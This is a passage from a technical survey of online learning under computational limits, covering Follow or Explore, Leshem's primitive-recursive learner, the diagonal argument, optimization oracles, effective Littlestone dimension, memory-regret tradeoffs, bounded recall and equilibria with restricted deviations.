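2. With probability $t^{-1/4}$ it explores, which means that it draws an active expert in proportion to the prior weights. Otherwise it follows the perturbed leader. It multiplies each active expert's estimated loss by the learning rate $t^{-3/4}$, adds the expert's complexity, subtracts a random head start and picks the expert with the lowest result.
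3. The chosen expert makes every decision for the next $t^{1/16}$ rounds, rounded down.
4. If the learner was exploring, it divides the loss from this phase by the probability that it would explore with this expert, and adds the result to the expert's estimated loss. If it was following the leader, it ignores the loss.

EXP4 uses feedback more efficiently, because it applies each observed loss to every expert that recommended the same action. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, explain that this is not valid when the environment reacts to the learner's actions, because the learner can find out how an expert would do if put in charge now only by putting it in charge. An expert with weight $w$ gets roughly a share $w$ of the exploratory phases, so the learner needs about $1/w$ of them to test it once. Regret therefore grows with a power of $1/w$ instead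 of with $\ln(1/w)$.

The entry times keep the active pool finite, so the learner can compute its choice. Poland and Hutter (2005) note in *Master Algorithms for Active Experts Problems based on Increasing Loss Values* that the entry times also bound the loss estimates. The learner divides by the prior weight, so an expert with a tiny weight could otherwise receive an enormous estimate. With these entry times, every active expert in phase $t$ has a weight of at least $t^{-1/16}$.

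The phases lengthen for the same reason as in de Farias and Megiddo's method, but very slowly, reaching two rounds in phase 65,536 and three in about phase 43 million. A learner with these settings would take a very long time to discover that cooperation works better against tit-for-tat.

### What the bound is worth

For every expert, the learner's expected loss over $T$ rounds exceeds the expert's by at most the order of

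$$\left(\frac{1}{w}\right)^{22} + k\,T^{9/10}.$$

This holds in every environment, but it evaluates the expert on the situations the learner got into. A learner stuck in hell therefore meets the guarantee trivially, as with de Farias and Megiddo's method. Poland and Hutter show that the learner becomes optimal in the long run if some computable strategy can always steer the environment back to the best course within a fixed number of rounds. If recovery takes longer and longer, the method can fail. In one version of heaven and hell, an agent in hell at time $t$ can leave by taking the right action $t$ times in a row. Follow or Explore almost surely ends up in hell for good, because it keeps exploring.

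Dividing the second term by $T$ gives $k/T^{1/10}$. The factor $T^{-1/10}$ alone takes $10^{20}$ rounds to fall to 1%. Poland and Hutter can reduce the exponent 9/10 to just above 2/3, but the bound then has an even higher power of $1/w$.

The first term is much worse. A ten-bit program has weight 1/1,024 and enters in phase $2^{160}$, or about $10^{48}$. For a 500-bit program, the first term is $2^{11{,}000}$, which has 3,312 digits. Poland and Hutter give the 500-bit example and call its weight "not distinguishable from zero in all practical situations". They conclude that the bound is relevant at most for small classes of experts with equal weights.

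Poland and Hutter believe that Follow or Explore usually learns slowly, though the loose bound doesn't prove it. Even when it has identified a bad expert, it continues to explore at the same rate, which is still 10% of the time after ten thousand phases. They also report simulations of the game of chicken, in which each player wants to defect while the other cooperates. Follow or Explore learned to defect against any opponent that gives in after a fixed number of defections, however large. Against AIXI, a Bayesian agent that learned faster, it gave in and cooperated.

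With full information and an environment that doesn't react, the bound for a 500-bit program was 13,200 over a million rounds, so the much larger numbers here come mainly from the restricted feedback. But the smaller bound assumed a learner that consults every program in every round, which no computer can do.

### Programs that never halt

Some programs run forever without producing a recommendation. Poland and Hutter treat such a program as recommending 0. The learner can't apply this rule, because a program that has run for a billion steps may still produce a recommendation on the next one. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. Follow or Explore is computable for any computable list of experts that always produce a recommendation, but not for the list of all programs.

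A step limit restores computability. At time $t$ the learner stops any program that has used $C_t$ steps and substitutes a default recommendation. It then competes with all programs that stay within the limit. If $C_t = 2^t$, for example, a program that needs $1{,}000\,t^3$ steps is too slow only in the first 23 rounds, while one that needs $3^t$ steps is too slow in every round. The learner is still impractical, since the limit at $t = 100$ is about $10^{30}$ steps for each program.

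*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) describes a learner that needs only one extra number to deal with non-halting programs. The number is how many programs of at most $n$ bits generate an infinite sequence of labels. In each round the learner runs all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel until that many have produced the next label, and it ignores the rest. If the true labels come from one of these programs, the learner eventually stops making errors. For $n = 500$ the number fits into 501 bits, but no general method can compute it.

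Leshem avoids the problem by admitting only primitive-recursive programs. In these, the number of repetitions of a loop is settled before the loop starts, so every program halts, though some take an astronomically long time. The learner uses exponential weights with full information. Expert $e$ (counting from 0) has prior weight $1/((e+1)(e+2))$ and enters in round $e(e+1)/2$. Until then the learner treats the expert's losses as equal to its own. Its regret against expert $e$, once that expert has entered, is at most

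$$\frac{e(e+1)}{2} + \sqrt{T}\,\Big(\ln\big((e+1)(e+2)\big) + 0.43\Big).$$

Over a million rounds, this is about 14,700 for expert 100. For expert 1,000, the first term alone is 500,500, which is more than the expected loss from flipping coins. Late entry therefore weakens the guarantee considerably, even with full information. If the list is ordered by length, a 500-bit program is roughly number $2^{500}$ and enters after about $2^{999}$ rounds. Any order is allowed, though, so someone who has an idea of which programs will do well can put them first.

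The learner can also do far better than any single expert. Leshem constructs a computable sequence on which every primitive-recursive predictor is wrong half the time in the long run, while the learner's error rate tends to zero. Some experts on the list store the beginning of this sequence in a table, and each later one stores a longer table. Every table eventually runs out, but the learner keeps switching to experts with longer ones.

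### The diagonal argument

All these learners use more computation than the experts they compete with. Follow or Explore with a step limit may have to run many programs up to the limit, and Leshem's learner is not itself primitive-recursive. A short diagonal argument shows that the extra computation is unavoidable.

Let $H$ be the class of all predictors that meet some resource limit. Let $p_t$ be the learner's probability of predicting 1 in round $t$, and suppose that a program can compute $p_t$ from the past labels within the same limit. The environment always picks the label that the learner is less likely to predict:

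$$y_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p_t \ge 1/2, \\ 1 & \text{if } p_t < 1/2. \end{cases}$$

The learner's expected loss is at least 1/2 in every round, so it is at least $T/2$ in total. An expert can compute $p_t$ by running the learner's program on the past labels, then predict 0 if $p_t \ge 1/2$ and 1 otherwise. This expert is right in every round, and it belongs to $H$ because it needs hardly more computation than the learner. The learner's regret is therefore at least $T/2$.

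For example, a learner might predict 1 with probability $(n_1 + 1)/(n + 2)$, where $n$ is the number of labels so far and $n_1$ is the number of 1s among them.

| Round | Learner's probability of 1 | Label | Learner's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 1 | 3/5 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 3/7 | 1 | 4/7 |
| Total | | | 3.34 |

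The labels alternate, so a two-state machine predicts them perfectly. The expert that outperforms the learner in this case is therefore simpler than the learner.

A learner with prior weights could have vanishing regret per round against each expert in a countable class separately. The diagonal argument rules out even that here, because a single program beats the learner by at least $T/2$ for every $T$. As with a deterministic learner, an oblivious environment could write down the labels in advance.

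### What the argument assumes about the class

The argument requires the class to contain the learner's opposite. It does if $H$ consists of everything computable in time $O(g(t))$, because comparing a probability with 1/2 and reversing the answer takes little extra time. Legg points out that the argument works for any measure of time or memory under which inverting one bit takes few resources. Under a fixed limit of, say, a million steps per round, the argument might not apply to a learner that uses every step, because its opposite would need a few more.

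Finite-state predictors meet the condition exactly. If a learner has $S$ states and assigns fixed probabilities to the labels in each state, the opposite machine keeps the same states and transitions but predicts the less likely label in every state, so it also has $S$ states. A learner that competes with all $S$-state predictors therefore needs more than $S$ states, and one that competes with finite-state predictors of every size needs unlimited memory.

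The expert in the proof uses the past labels. Without them, it would have to reconstruct the whole sequence by running the learner for every round so far. If the learner takes $t^2$ steps in round $t$, this takes about $t^3/3$ steps, so the class would need a higher time limit. The class of primitive-recursive programs allows this reconstruction, and so does the class of all programs that always halt. Therefore, no computable learner has vanishing regret per round against every program that always halts.

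Exponential weights usually produces irrational probabilities, which a program can only approximate. When $p_t$ is close to 1/2, an approximation may not show whether it is above or below. The environment and the expert can both use the same approximation in place of $p_t$. If it is accurate to within $\epsilon$, the learner loses at least $1/2 - \epsilon$ per round and the expert still makes no errors. Leshem uses $\epsilon = 1/6$, which gives a regret of at least $T/3$.

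Every computable sequence has some program that predicts it perfectly, but no single program within the resource limit can do nearly as well on all of these sequences. This obstacle applies to a single learner fixed in advance, as Suwandi (2026) also specifies in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*.

### Why random choice does not help

Randomizing reduces the learner's expected loss from $T$ to about $T/2$, as it did in the game with the two constant experts. But here one expert loses nothing, so the regret is still about $T/2$. The environment and the expert need only the learner's probabilities, which the past labels determine, so they don't have to predict its coin flips.

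A learner might try to make its probabilities hard to compute. If it flips $r$ coins in a round, calculating the exact probability by running its program on every outcome takes $2^r$ runs, which may exceed the limit. This doesn't help against the class of all programs that always halt, since enough simulation can estimate the probability to any accuracy, as Legg notes. It might help under a tight time limit, so the proof has to assume that the probabilities are computable within the limit.

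An agent whose probabilities are easy to compute therefore cannot have low regret against every program it could have run instead. To achieve low regret, an agent must use more computation than the programs it is compared with, though not necessarily much more. If each expert takes $t^2$ steps and the active pool grows like $\log t$, the learner needs on the order of $t^2 \log t$ steps plus the overhead of simulation. A similar result holds for the boundedly rational inductive agents discussed later. A slower-growing pool reduces the extra work but delays each expert's entry.

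Legg proves that a deterministic predictor must be at least about $n$ bits long if it eventually stops making errors on every sequence generated by a program of at most $n$ bits. This holds however much time and memory the predictor has. The learner that stores how many of these programs generate infinite sequences comes close to this minimum, with a length of $n$ bits plus a term of order $\log n$.

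## What the learner must compute and remember

The diagonal argument shows that a learner needs somewhat more computation than the experts it competes with. Known learners usually need far more, because a class can contain an enormous number of experts, each easy to run. Exponential weights updates the weight of each of the $N$ experts in every round. It needs about $\ln N/(2\epsilon^2)$ rounds to bring its average regret per round down to $\epsilon$, so it makes about $N \ln N/(2\epsilon^2)$ updates. For about a million experts ($2^{20}$) and $\epsilon = 1\%$, that is 69,000 rounds and 73 billion updates.

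### Running time with an optimization oracle

For some large classes, a program can find the best expert on past data without checking every expert. For example, the number of routes through a road network grows exponentially with the network's size, but fast algorithms find the shortest one. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) ask how much such a program, called an optimization oracle, helps a learner that knows nothing else about the class. Their learner can call the oracle or look up one expert's loss in one round, and each of these operations counts as one step.

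With these tools the learner can reduce its average regret to $\epsilon$ in about $\sqrt{N}/\epsilon^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million experts and $\epsilon = 1\%$, that is about 10 million steps instead of 73 billion. But the learner takes only a few steps per round, so it needs about 10 million rounds instead of 69,000. Its regret after $T$ rounds is of order $N^{1/4}\sqrt{T}$, compared with $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ for exponential weights. Reducing computation at the expense of more rounds is useful when the rounds are themselves part of a computation, as when a program solves a game by playing against itself, but less useful to an agent that suffers a real loss in every round.

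The method relies on leaders, the experts that had the lowest total loss at some point in the game. The oracle finds the current leader in one step. If there are at most $\sqrt{N}$ leaders in the whole game, the learner needs to compete only with them. If there are more, the learner also draws a random sample of somewhat more than $\sqrt{N}$ experts, which probably includes one of the last $\sqrt{N}$ leaders. No other expert had a lower total loss when that sampled leader led, so matching its loss is enough up to that point. At most $\sqrt{N}$ different leaders appear afterward, including the best expert of the whole game.

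Hazan and Koren also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Even with both subroutines, a learner needs on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, to bring its average regret below a fixed constant. If the data were independent draws from a distribution, a sample of order $\log N$ and a single call to the oracle would be enough. Being able to optimize quickly on past data therefore helps much less against an adversary than in ordinary statistical learning.

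### Optimal learners that no program can run

For infinite classes, the construction with the smallest regret bound used the Standard Optimal Algorithm, which has to compare Littlestone dimensions in every round. If the class is finite and given as a table of $n$ entries, a program can compute its dimension in about $n^{\log n}$ steps, which is more than any polynomial. In 2017 Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved that no method could be much faster, even for a rough approximation, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, meaning that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. The hypothesis turned out to be false in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, so their theorem is no longer evidence that the task is hard. The refutation doesn't supply a fast method, though. Manurangsi's 2022 results also use a different assumption, about finding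 hidden groups in random graphs, which the refutation leaves open.

For infinite classes, an optimal learner may be impossible to compute, not just slow. Littlestone restricted his original paper to finite classes to avoid what he called "computability issues". Hasrati and Ben-David (2023), in *On Computable Online Learning*, construct a class of computable functions with finite Littlestone dimension for which no program achieves the smallest possible number of errors.

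They also show that it is harder to compute a learner that is optimal at every stage of the game than one that is optimal only in its total number of errors. For example, a class might consist of $2^d$ thresholds and one extra function, which assigns label 1 to exactly $d - 1$ special points that every threshold labels 0. The first special point with label 1 reveals the extra function, so a learner can avoid all further errors. A learner that gets all the other special points wrong still makes fewer than $d$ errors on them, and $d$ is the best guarantee for the whole class. The Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes these avoidable errors. For some classes, a program can match its guarantee on total errors but not its behaviour after every history.

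*Effective Littlestone Dimension* (Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2024) describes a starker example that goes back to Hasrati and Ben-David, a class of Littlestone dimension 1. Each function in the class assigns the label 1 to only finitely many numbers, so every expert is a finite list. A learner without computational limits errs at most once on this class, but no program has a finite bound on its errors.

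To find out when a program can learn a class, Delle Rose and colleagues modify the definition of Littlestone dimension. A class has Littlestone dimension at most $d$ if every complete tree of depth $d + 1$ has a path whose labels no function in the class produces. Its effective dimension is at most $d$ if a program can find such a path in any tree of that depth. Given a program that always answers and makes at most $d$ errors, we can find such a path by running it down the tree and always taking the branch it didn't predict. The program would make $d + 1$ errors on this path, so no function in the class can produce the path's labels.

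The converse fails, even for effective dimension 2. The proof starts by building a small class that defeats one given program:

1. Ask the program for the label of the number 1. While it runs, add the requirements $f(1) = f(2)$, $f(1) = f(3)$ and so on, one at a time.
2. If the program never answers, the requirements continue forever. Only the two constant functions meet them, and the program has failed because it made no prediction.
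3. If the program answers, require $f(1)$ to be the opposite label. Then repeat the procedure from the next number that no requirement has mentioned.

A program that always answers faces a single function, which it gets wrong every time. But another program could easily learn a class of one or two functions, so the full proof combines these constructions into one class that defeats every program. The learner avoids this difficulty if it knows in advance how large the numbers in the game can get. Only finitely many labellings are then possible, and the path-finding program can rule out enough of them that the learner makes no more errors than the effective dimension.

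### Pruning the pool of experts

Besides running the Standard Optimal Algorithm, the reduction from regret to perfect experts must keep one expert for every mistake schedule. Most of these experts end up predicting a sequence of labels that no function in the class could produce. Attias and colleagues remove them during the game with a subroutine that checks whether any function in the class fits a given set of labelled examples.

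Their learner keeps a pool of label sequences for the instances seen so far. Each sequence has its own copy of a base learner, which makes at most $M$ errors whenever some function in the class makes none. When a new instance arrives, the learner does the following.

1. It extends each sequence in two ways, with label 0 and with label 1.
2. It asks the subroutine about each extension and discards those that no function fits.
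3. It discards any sequence that has now disagreed with its base learner more than $M$ times.
4. It weights each remaining sequence by $e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is the sequence's past loss, times the number of mistake schedules that could still continue it.
5. It predicts each label with probability proportional to the total weight of the sequences that end in it.

The weights in step 4 let one sequence represent a group of the original experts. Pruning cannot worsen the regret bound, because it only lowers the total weight and the labels of the best function in the class pass both tests in every round.

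The VC dimension limits the size of the pool because, by Sauer's lemma, a class with VC dimension $v$ can label $t$ points in at most about $t^v$ ways. The learner therefore uses on the order of $T^{v+1}$ questions in total. If $v = 1$ and the Littlestone dimension is 10, the pool never exceeds about ten thousand sequences over ten thousand rounds, instead of $3 \times 10^{33}$ schedules, and pruning takes about $10^8$ questions. The Littlestone dimension, which is larger than the VC dimension, still determines the regret.

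The learner still needs a base learner it can run, which may rule out the Standard Optimal Algorithm. Some base learners use only the subroutine, but their error bound is exponential in the Littlestone dimension $d$, which raises the regret bound from order $\sqrt{dT}$ to order $\sqrt{2^{O(d)}\,T}$, ignoring logarithms. An exponential dependence on $d$ is unavoidable for learners that can access the class only through such subroutines.

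A learner can also ask fewer questions by working with a random sample of the rounds, but its regret is then higher. For $v = 1$ and a fixed Littlestone dimension, reducing the number of questions from order $T^2$ to order $T^{1.5}$ raises the regret from order $\sqrt{T}$ to order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors.

Attias and colleagues prove that very few questions are not enough, even if an oracle answers each one with the best function in the class on data the learner chooses. In their example, the instances are divided into hidden blocks. Each function labels one block 1 and everything else 0, so the Littlestone dimension is only 1. The environment picks two blocks the learner has no information about and shows the learner new points from both, labeling one block 1 and the other 0. The labels look like coin flips to the learner. An answer from the oracle might reveal which points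 belong together, so the environment moves to a new pair of blocks after every question.

A learner that asks $Q$ questions faces at most $Q + 1$ pairs. It loses 1/2 on average in every round without a question, or at least $(T - Q)/2$ in total. About half of all labels are 1, and one of the blocks contains at least a share $1/(Q+1)$ of these. The function for that block errs only on the other 1s, so the learner's expected regret is at least

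$$\frac{T}{2(Q+1)} - \frac{Q}{2}.$$

With 99 questions in a million rounds, this lower bound on regret is about 4,950. With unlimited questions, the known upper bound for a class of dimension 1 is about 2,630. The lower bound is of order $T/Q$ when $Q$ is well below $\sqrt{T}$, and the result gives no bound for larger $Q$. Nobody knows the best achievable regret for between $\sqrt{T}$ and $T^{v+1}$ questions. The proof assumes that the learner doesn't know the class in advance, so it applies to general-purpose learners but not to one designed for a particular class.

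### When low regret is computationally hard

Assuming an oracle leaves out the work of finding the best expert, which may itself be infeasible. *Bandits with Single-Peaked Preferences and Limited Resources* (Ben-Porat, Keinan and Torkan, 2026) studies a platform that pays a few content creators each day within a budget and shows each user the work of one of them. An expert here is a fixed assignment of users to creators, which is about as simple as an expert can be. But even if the platform knows every user's average tastes, finding the best assignment is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing more than $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of its value.

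An efficient learner with vanishing regret would solve this problem, because one could run it on simulated users with known tastes until its assignments were nearly optimal. Such a learner therefore cannot exist unless NP-hard problems have efficient algorithms, and whether they do was still unknown in late 2026. In 2016 Daskalakis and Syrgkanis similarly proved that, unless NP = RP, no efficient learner has vanishing regret when bidding in many simultaneous second-price auctions, even if each bidder wants only one item.

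The learner can respond by lowering the standard, for instance by comparing itself with half the value of the best assignment, which a simple greedy method can reach. Or the problem may have structure that makes optimization easy. Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that the creators can be ordered, such as from left-wing to right-wing, so that each user's liking rises to a single peak and then falls. For $U$ users and $K$ creators, an efficient learner then has regret of order $UKT^{2/3}$ against the true optimum, up to logarithmic factors, even if it doesn't know the creators' order.

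#### Easy from independent data, hard online

In other cases, learning from independent examples is easy and only the online problem is hard. *A Computational Separation between Private Learning and Online Learning* (Bun, 2020) uses a class that Avrim Blum designed in the 1990s. The class requires a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Blum uses this function to build a very long sequence of strings, each labeled 0 or 1. Given any string in the sequence, a program can quickly compute any later string and its label. It cannot feasibly work backwards, and the earlier labels look like coin flips.

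If the examples are independent draws, the learner remembers the string earliest in the sequence among those it has seen, and computes forwards from it. After 99 examples, a new string has about a 1% chance of coming before all of them, so the learner knows the label 99% of the time. If an adversary presents the sequence in reverse, each new string comes before all those already seen, and an efficient learner does hardly better than guessing.

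A secret key determines each sequence, and every possible key corresponds to one expert. For strings of 10,000 bits the key has 99 bits, so there are $2^{99}$ experts, or about $6 \times 10^{29}$. Each expert is fast, and one is always right. Majority voting would make at most 99 errors, but it would have to consult all the experts. Bun proves that no efficient learner can keep its regret below $T^{1-c}$ times a polynomial in the string length, for any choice of polynomial and any fixed $c > 0$.

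Bun gives an algorithm that learns the class efficiently from independent data while protecting the privacy of each example. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm that is replicable, meaning that it usually produces the same output on two different samples if it uses the same random bits. Neither privacy nor replicability makes efficient online learning possible.

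Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of cryptography depends on them. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not rule them out. It shows that 3-SAT can be solved in less than exponential time, which can still be far more than polynomial time, and Bun's theorem only needs functions that resist polynomial-time attacks.

#### A gap in the size of the regret

Limited computation can also raise the lowest regret a learner can achieve without making low regret impossible. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization* (Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan, 2026) studies learners that choose a point in $d$-dimensional space each round. The learner competes with strategies that switch $k$ times but keep returning to the same few points, $m$ in total. The losses are exp-concave, a type of curvature that squared error has on a bounded range.

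A learner with unlimited time can cover the space with a fine grid, treat each grid point as an expert and remember which points were good before. Its regret is of order $md + k$, up to logarithms, but the number of grid points is exponential in $d$. The known efficient learners start again after every switch, which adds regret of order $d$ each time, so their total regret is of order $dk$. With $d = 100$, $k = 1{,}000$ and $m = 2$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, their regret is 100,000, compared with 1,200 for the learner with unlimited time. Assos and colleagues prove that efficient learners cannot do much better than order $k\sqrt{d}$, which is 10,000 here, even if the strategy uses only two points.

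The proof assumes the hypergraphic planted-clique conjecture. In a random hypergraph, a coin flip decides whether to connect each group of $r$ vertices. Someone may then secretly pick a moderately large set of vertices and connect every group of $r$ within it. According to the conjecture, no polynomial-time test can reliably detect this if the secret set is much smaller than the square root of the number of vertices. The proof converts the connections into losses. If there is a secret set, some two-point strategy does much better than staying at the origin, so a learner with low regret must also do better. If there is none, the losses are random and no learner can gain much. Measuring the learner's gains would therefore reveal whether there is a secret set.

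The conjecture concerns typical random inputs and polynomial time, so the new algorithms for 3-SAT do not settle it. It is less well supported than the belief that P differs from NP, because even a proof that P differs from NP would not imply the conjecture. The gap between $k\sqrt{d}$ and $dk$ also remains open.

### Remembering only some of the experts

Exponential weights stores a number for every expert. Srinivas, Woodruff and colleagues (2022), in *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem*, ask whether a learner can manage with less. They prove that keeping average regret below $\delta$ takes memory of at least the order of

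$$\frac{N}{\delta^2 T}$$

bits, even if each round is an independent draw from the same distribution. With a million experts and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, an average regret of 10% requires 100 bits, 1% requires 10,000, and 0.1% requires a million, or about one bit per expert. A longer game reduces the requirement because the learner can test small groups of experts one after another.

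Achieving low regret takes less memory than finding a good expert. Suppose half the experts are right throughout the first half of the game, a different half are right throughout the second, and only one expert belongs to both groups. To name this expert at the end, a learner must remember the whole first group, which takes memory of order $N$. To have low regret, it only has to find one expert from the first group and later one from the second.

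Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning*, show that an oblivious environment is no harder than independent data for a learner with limited memory. With memory $S$, their learner has regret of order $\sqrt{NT/S}$, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound. The basic version divides the game into periods and keeps a small pool of experts.

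1. It adds a few randomly chosen experts to the pool.
2. It runs exponential weights on the pool until the period ends.
3. It compares each expert's loss since joining with that of an imaginary strategy that follows, in every period, whichever other expert in the pool did best in that period. It evicts experts that did no better than this strategy.

The test in step 3 keeps the pool small. The lead that the survivors need roughly doubles with each additional survivor, and no lead can exceed $T$, so only about $\log_2 T$ experts survive, or about 20 in a million rounds.

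The test is also safe, because if the pool would evict the best expert of the whole game, the other experts in the pool have done about as well, and the learner hardly needs the best one. If the pool would never evict the best expert, the learner has to draw it only once, which takes about $N$ draws on average. However, one new expert can change which others survive, and most of the proof deals with this difficulty. The final algorithm keeps several pools and merges them only occasionally, so that a single arrival rarely affects the rest.

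The learner's running time per round is proportional to its memory $S$. It needs about $N/(S\epsilon^2)$ rounds to reach average regret $\epsilon$, so the total running time is again about $N/\epsilon^2$. Without an optimization oracle, using less memory spreads the computation over more rounds but doesn't reduce it.

Forgetting is more dangerous in a reactive environment, which can see which experts the learner has followed and make them fail. Peng and Rubinstein prove that in this setting, a learner with $N$ experts needs memory of order $\sqrt{N}$, up to logarithmic factors, and that this is enough for vanishing average regret. For a million experts, $\sqrt{N}$ is a thousand. If the environment also sees the learner's current probabilities, the learner needs memory of order $N$, and exponential weights is close to the best possible. All these figures include only what the learner stores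 about the experts, and experts that are programs need memory of their own.

With bandit feedback, the learner can save memory by keeping records for groups of actions. Xu and Zhao (2020), in *Memory-Constrained No-Regret Learning in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits*, divide $K$ actions into about $\sqrt{K}$ groups of $\sqrt{K}$. The learner picks a group, spends a while learning which of its actions is best, and then forgets everything except how well the group did. For 10,000 actions, it stores about 200 numbers. Its regret against an oblivious environment is of order $T^{3/4}K^{1/4}$, up to logarithms, instead of the usual $\sqrt{KT}$. With 10,000 actions and $10^8$ rounds, the regret is 10% of the number of rounds instead of 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Nesting groups within groups reduces the memory to order $\log K$, but the regret then grows almost in proportion to $T$.

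### Finite automata and bounded recall

Even with only two experts, exponential weights needs more and more memory as the game goes on, because the total losses it tracks keep growing. Lehrer and Solan (2003), in *No-Regret with Bounded Computational Capacity*, show that a finite automaton can keep its average regret against constant actions below any chosen $\delta > 0$ forever. The automaton plays an ordinary low-regret strategy for a block of $n$ rounds, clears its memory and starts again. Its average regret is never much more than the strategy's average regret over a single block.

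For yes-or-no labels and the experts "always 0" and "always 1", the automaton only has to remember how many rounds of the block have passed and how many labels were 1. With blocks of 100 rounds, that takes 5,050 states, or 13 bits of memory. Exponential weights has regret of at most 5.9 in each block, so average regret stays below 5.9%. To get below 1%, the automaton needs blocks of 3,466 rounds and about 6 million states, or only 23 bits. These results don't conflict with the diagonal argument, because constant experts have only one state each.

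A learner with bounded recall has no internal state and sees only the last $k$ rounds, so it cannot count rounds to know when a block begins. Lehrer and Solan solve this by having the learner mark the start of each block of $k$ rounds with its own actions. It takes the same action about $\sqrt{k}$ times in a row, and it avoids doing so at any other time. It can then tell where the block started by looking for this run. The marks and the precautions against false ones take up at most about $2\sqrt{k}$ rounds per block, which is 2% of the rounds for $k = 10{,}000$. Average regret is of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the marks don't change its order.

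### Why a sliding window fails

A simpler idea is to run exponential weights on the last $M$ rounds, dropping the oldest round whenever a new one arrives. Schneider and Vodrahalli (2022), in *Online Learning with Bounded Recall*, prove that this fails however large $M$ is. Organizations that must delete data after a fixed period face this problem in practice. Schneider and Vodrahalli also mention language models, which can use only a limited amount of preceding text.

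Their counterexample has two actions, A and B, which pay 1 or 0. The table shows it for $M = 300$. The learner almost always takes the action that earned more in its window, so the figures don't account for a few rounds around each change of leader.

| Rounds | Action that pays 1 | Learner's action | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–300 | A | A | 300 |
| 301–500 | B | A until round 450, then B | 50 |
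| 501–600 | A | B | 0 |
| 601–900 | neither | either | 0 |

Always taking A earns 400, so the learner's regret is 50. The loss occurs in rounds 501 to 600. Each time A succeeds, the new success enters the learner's window as an old success for A drops out. The score stays at 100 to 200 in favour of B, so the learner keeps choosing B. By round 900 the window is empty, so the environment can repeat the same 900 rounds forever. Average regret is then 1/18, or about 5.6%, for any $M$. A learner that remembered all 900 rounds would have stayed with A throughout, since A's total is always ahead.

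Unlike a sliding window, restarting works: a learner that wipes its memory every $M$ rounds and runs exponential weights in between has average regret of order $\sqrt{\ln N/M}$. For 1,024 experts and $M = 10{,}000$, the earlier bound of 186 applies to each block, so average regret stays below 1.9% forever. No learner that sees only the last $M$ rounds can improve on this order, because $M$ rounds are too few to detect an advantage smaller than about $1/\sqrt{M}$.

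Restarting at fixed times requires a clock, and the learner does badly for a while after each restart. Schneider and Vodrahalli avoid both problems with a learner that, in each round, picks a new random starting point among the last $M$ rounds and runs exponential weights only on what has happened since then. Its regret has the same order as with fixed restarts. Recent rounds count for much more, since the most recent is almost always included and the oldest almost never. Schneider and Vodrahalli prove that some such imbalance is necessary without a clock, because any rule that ignores the order of the last $M$ rounds then has average regret that does not shrink as $M$ grows.

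## When opponents or the environment are also limited in computation

The bounds so far allow the environment unlimited computing power. Real opponents and natural processes have limits too, and a learner that can rely on those limits may do better. In a game, the limits affect which outcomes are stable and whether a learner can exploit its opponent. In prediction, they can make it possible to learn some classes, such as thresholds, that cannot be learned against an unlimited adversary.

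### Equilibria with restricted deviations

Suppose several players repeat a game for $T$ rounds, and each has low regret against its own comparison class. Let $\ell_i(a, b)$ be player $i$'s loss when it takes action $a$ and the others take actions $b$, and let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be these actions in round $t$. If player $i$'s regret against its class $H_i$ is at most $R_i$, then for every expert $h$ in $H_i$

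$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_i(a_t, b_t) \le \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_i(h_t, b_t) + \frac{R_i}{T}.$$

Suppose a referee picks one of the $T$ rounds at random and tells all players to repeat what they did in it. The left side is player $i$'s expected loss if everyone obeys. The first term on the right is its expected loss if it commits in advance to playing what expert $h$ recommends given the chosen round's history, while the others still obey. Such a commitment lowers player $i$'s expected loss by at most $R_i/T$.

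If the experts are the constant actions, this makes average play an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint distribution of actions in which no player gains much by ignoring the referee and always taking the same action. For other classes, the definition is the same except that only deviations in $H_i$ count.

A smaller class rules out fewer outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, mutual defection is the only equilibrium if both classes contain "always defect", because every round of cooperation adds to a player's regret against that expert. If both classes contain only "always cooperate", every outcome is an equilibrium, including mutual cooperation, because switching to cooperation never raises a player's payoff. If only player 1's class contains "always defect", player 1 must defect but player 2 may cooperate forever and earn nothing, so a smaller class can also leave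 a player open to exploitation.

Classes of programs have a similar effect. In this version of Matching Pennies, player 1 wins if the choices match and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose the players repeat the following four rounds forever.

| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | player 1 |
| 2 | heads | tails | player 2 |
| 3 | tails | tails | player 1 |
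| 4 | tails | heads | player 2 |

Each player wins half the time, as it would with either constant action, so neither has regret against constant actions. But each player always plays the opposite of its move two rounds earlier, so an expert that remembers the opponent's last two moves could win every round from the third on. If either class contains such an expert, the cycle is no longer an equilibrium.

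As the classes grow, play has to look random to more and more experts. If the players have unlimited computation, keeping a long game of this kind in approximate equilibrium takes a number of random bits proportional to the number of rounds. If one-way functions exist and the players can run only polynomial-time programs, each player can stretch a short random seed into moves that look random to the others.

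Limited computation can also make an equilibrium easier to find. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) shows how to compute an approximate Nash equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game in polynomial time, given standard cryptographic assumptions. The players deter deviations by threatening punishment. Cryptography lets them coordinate through their moves alone, because no player has enough computing power to break it.

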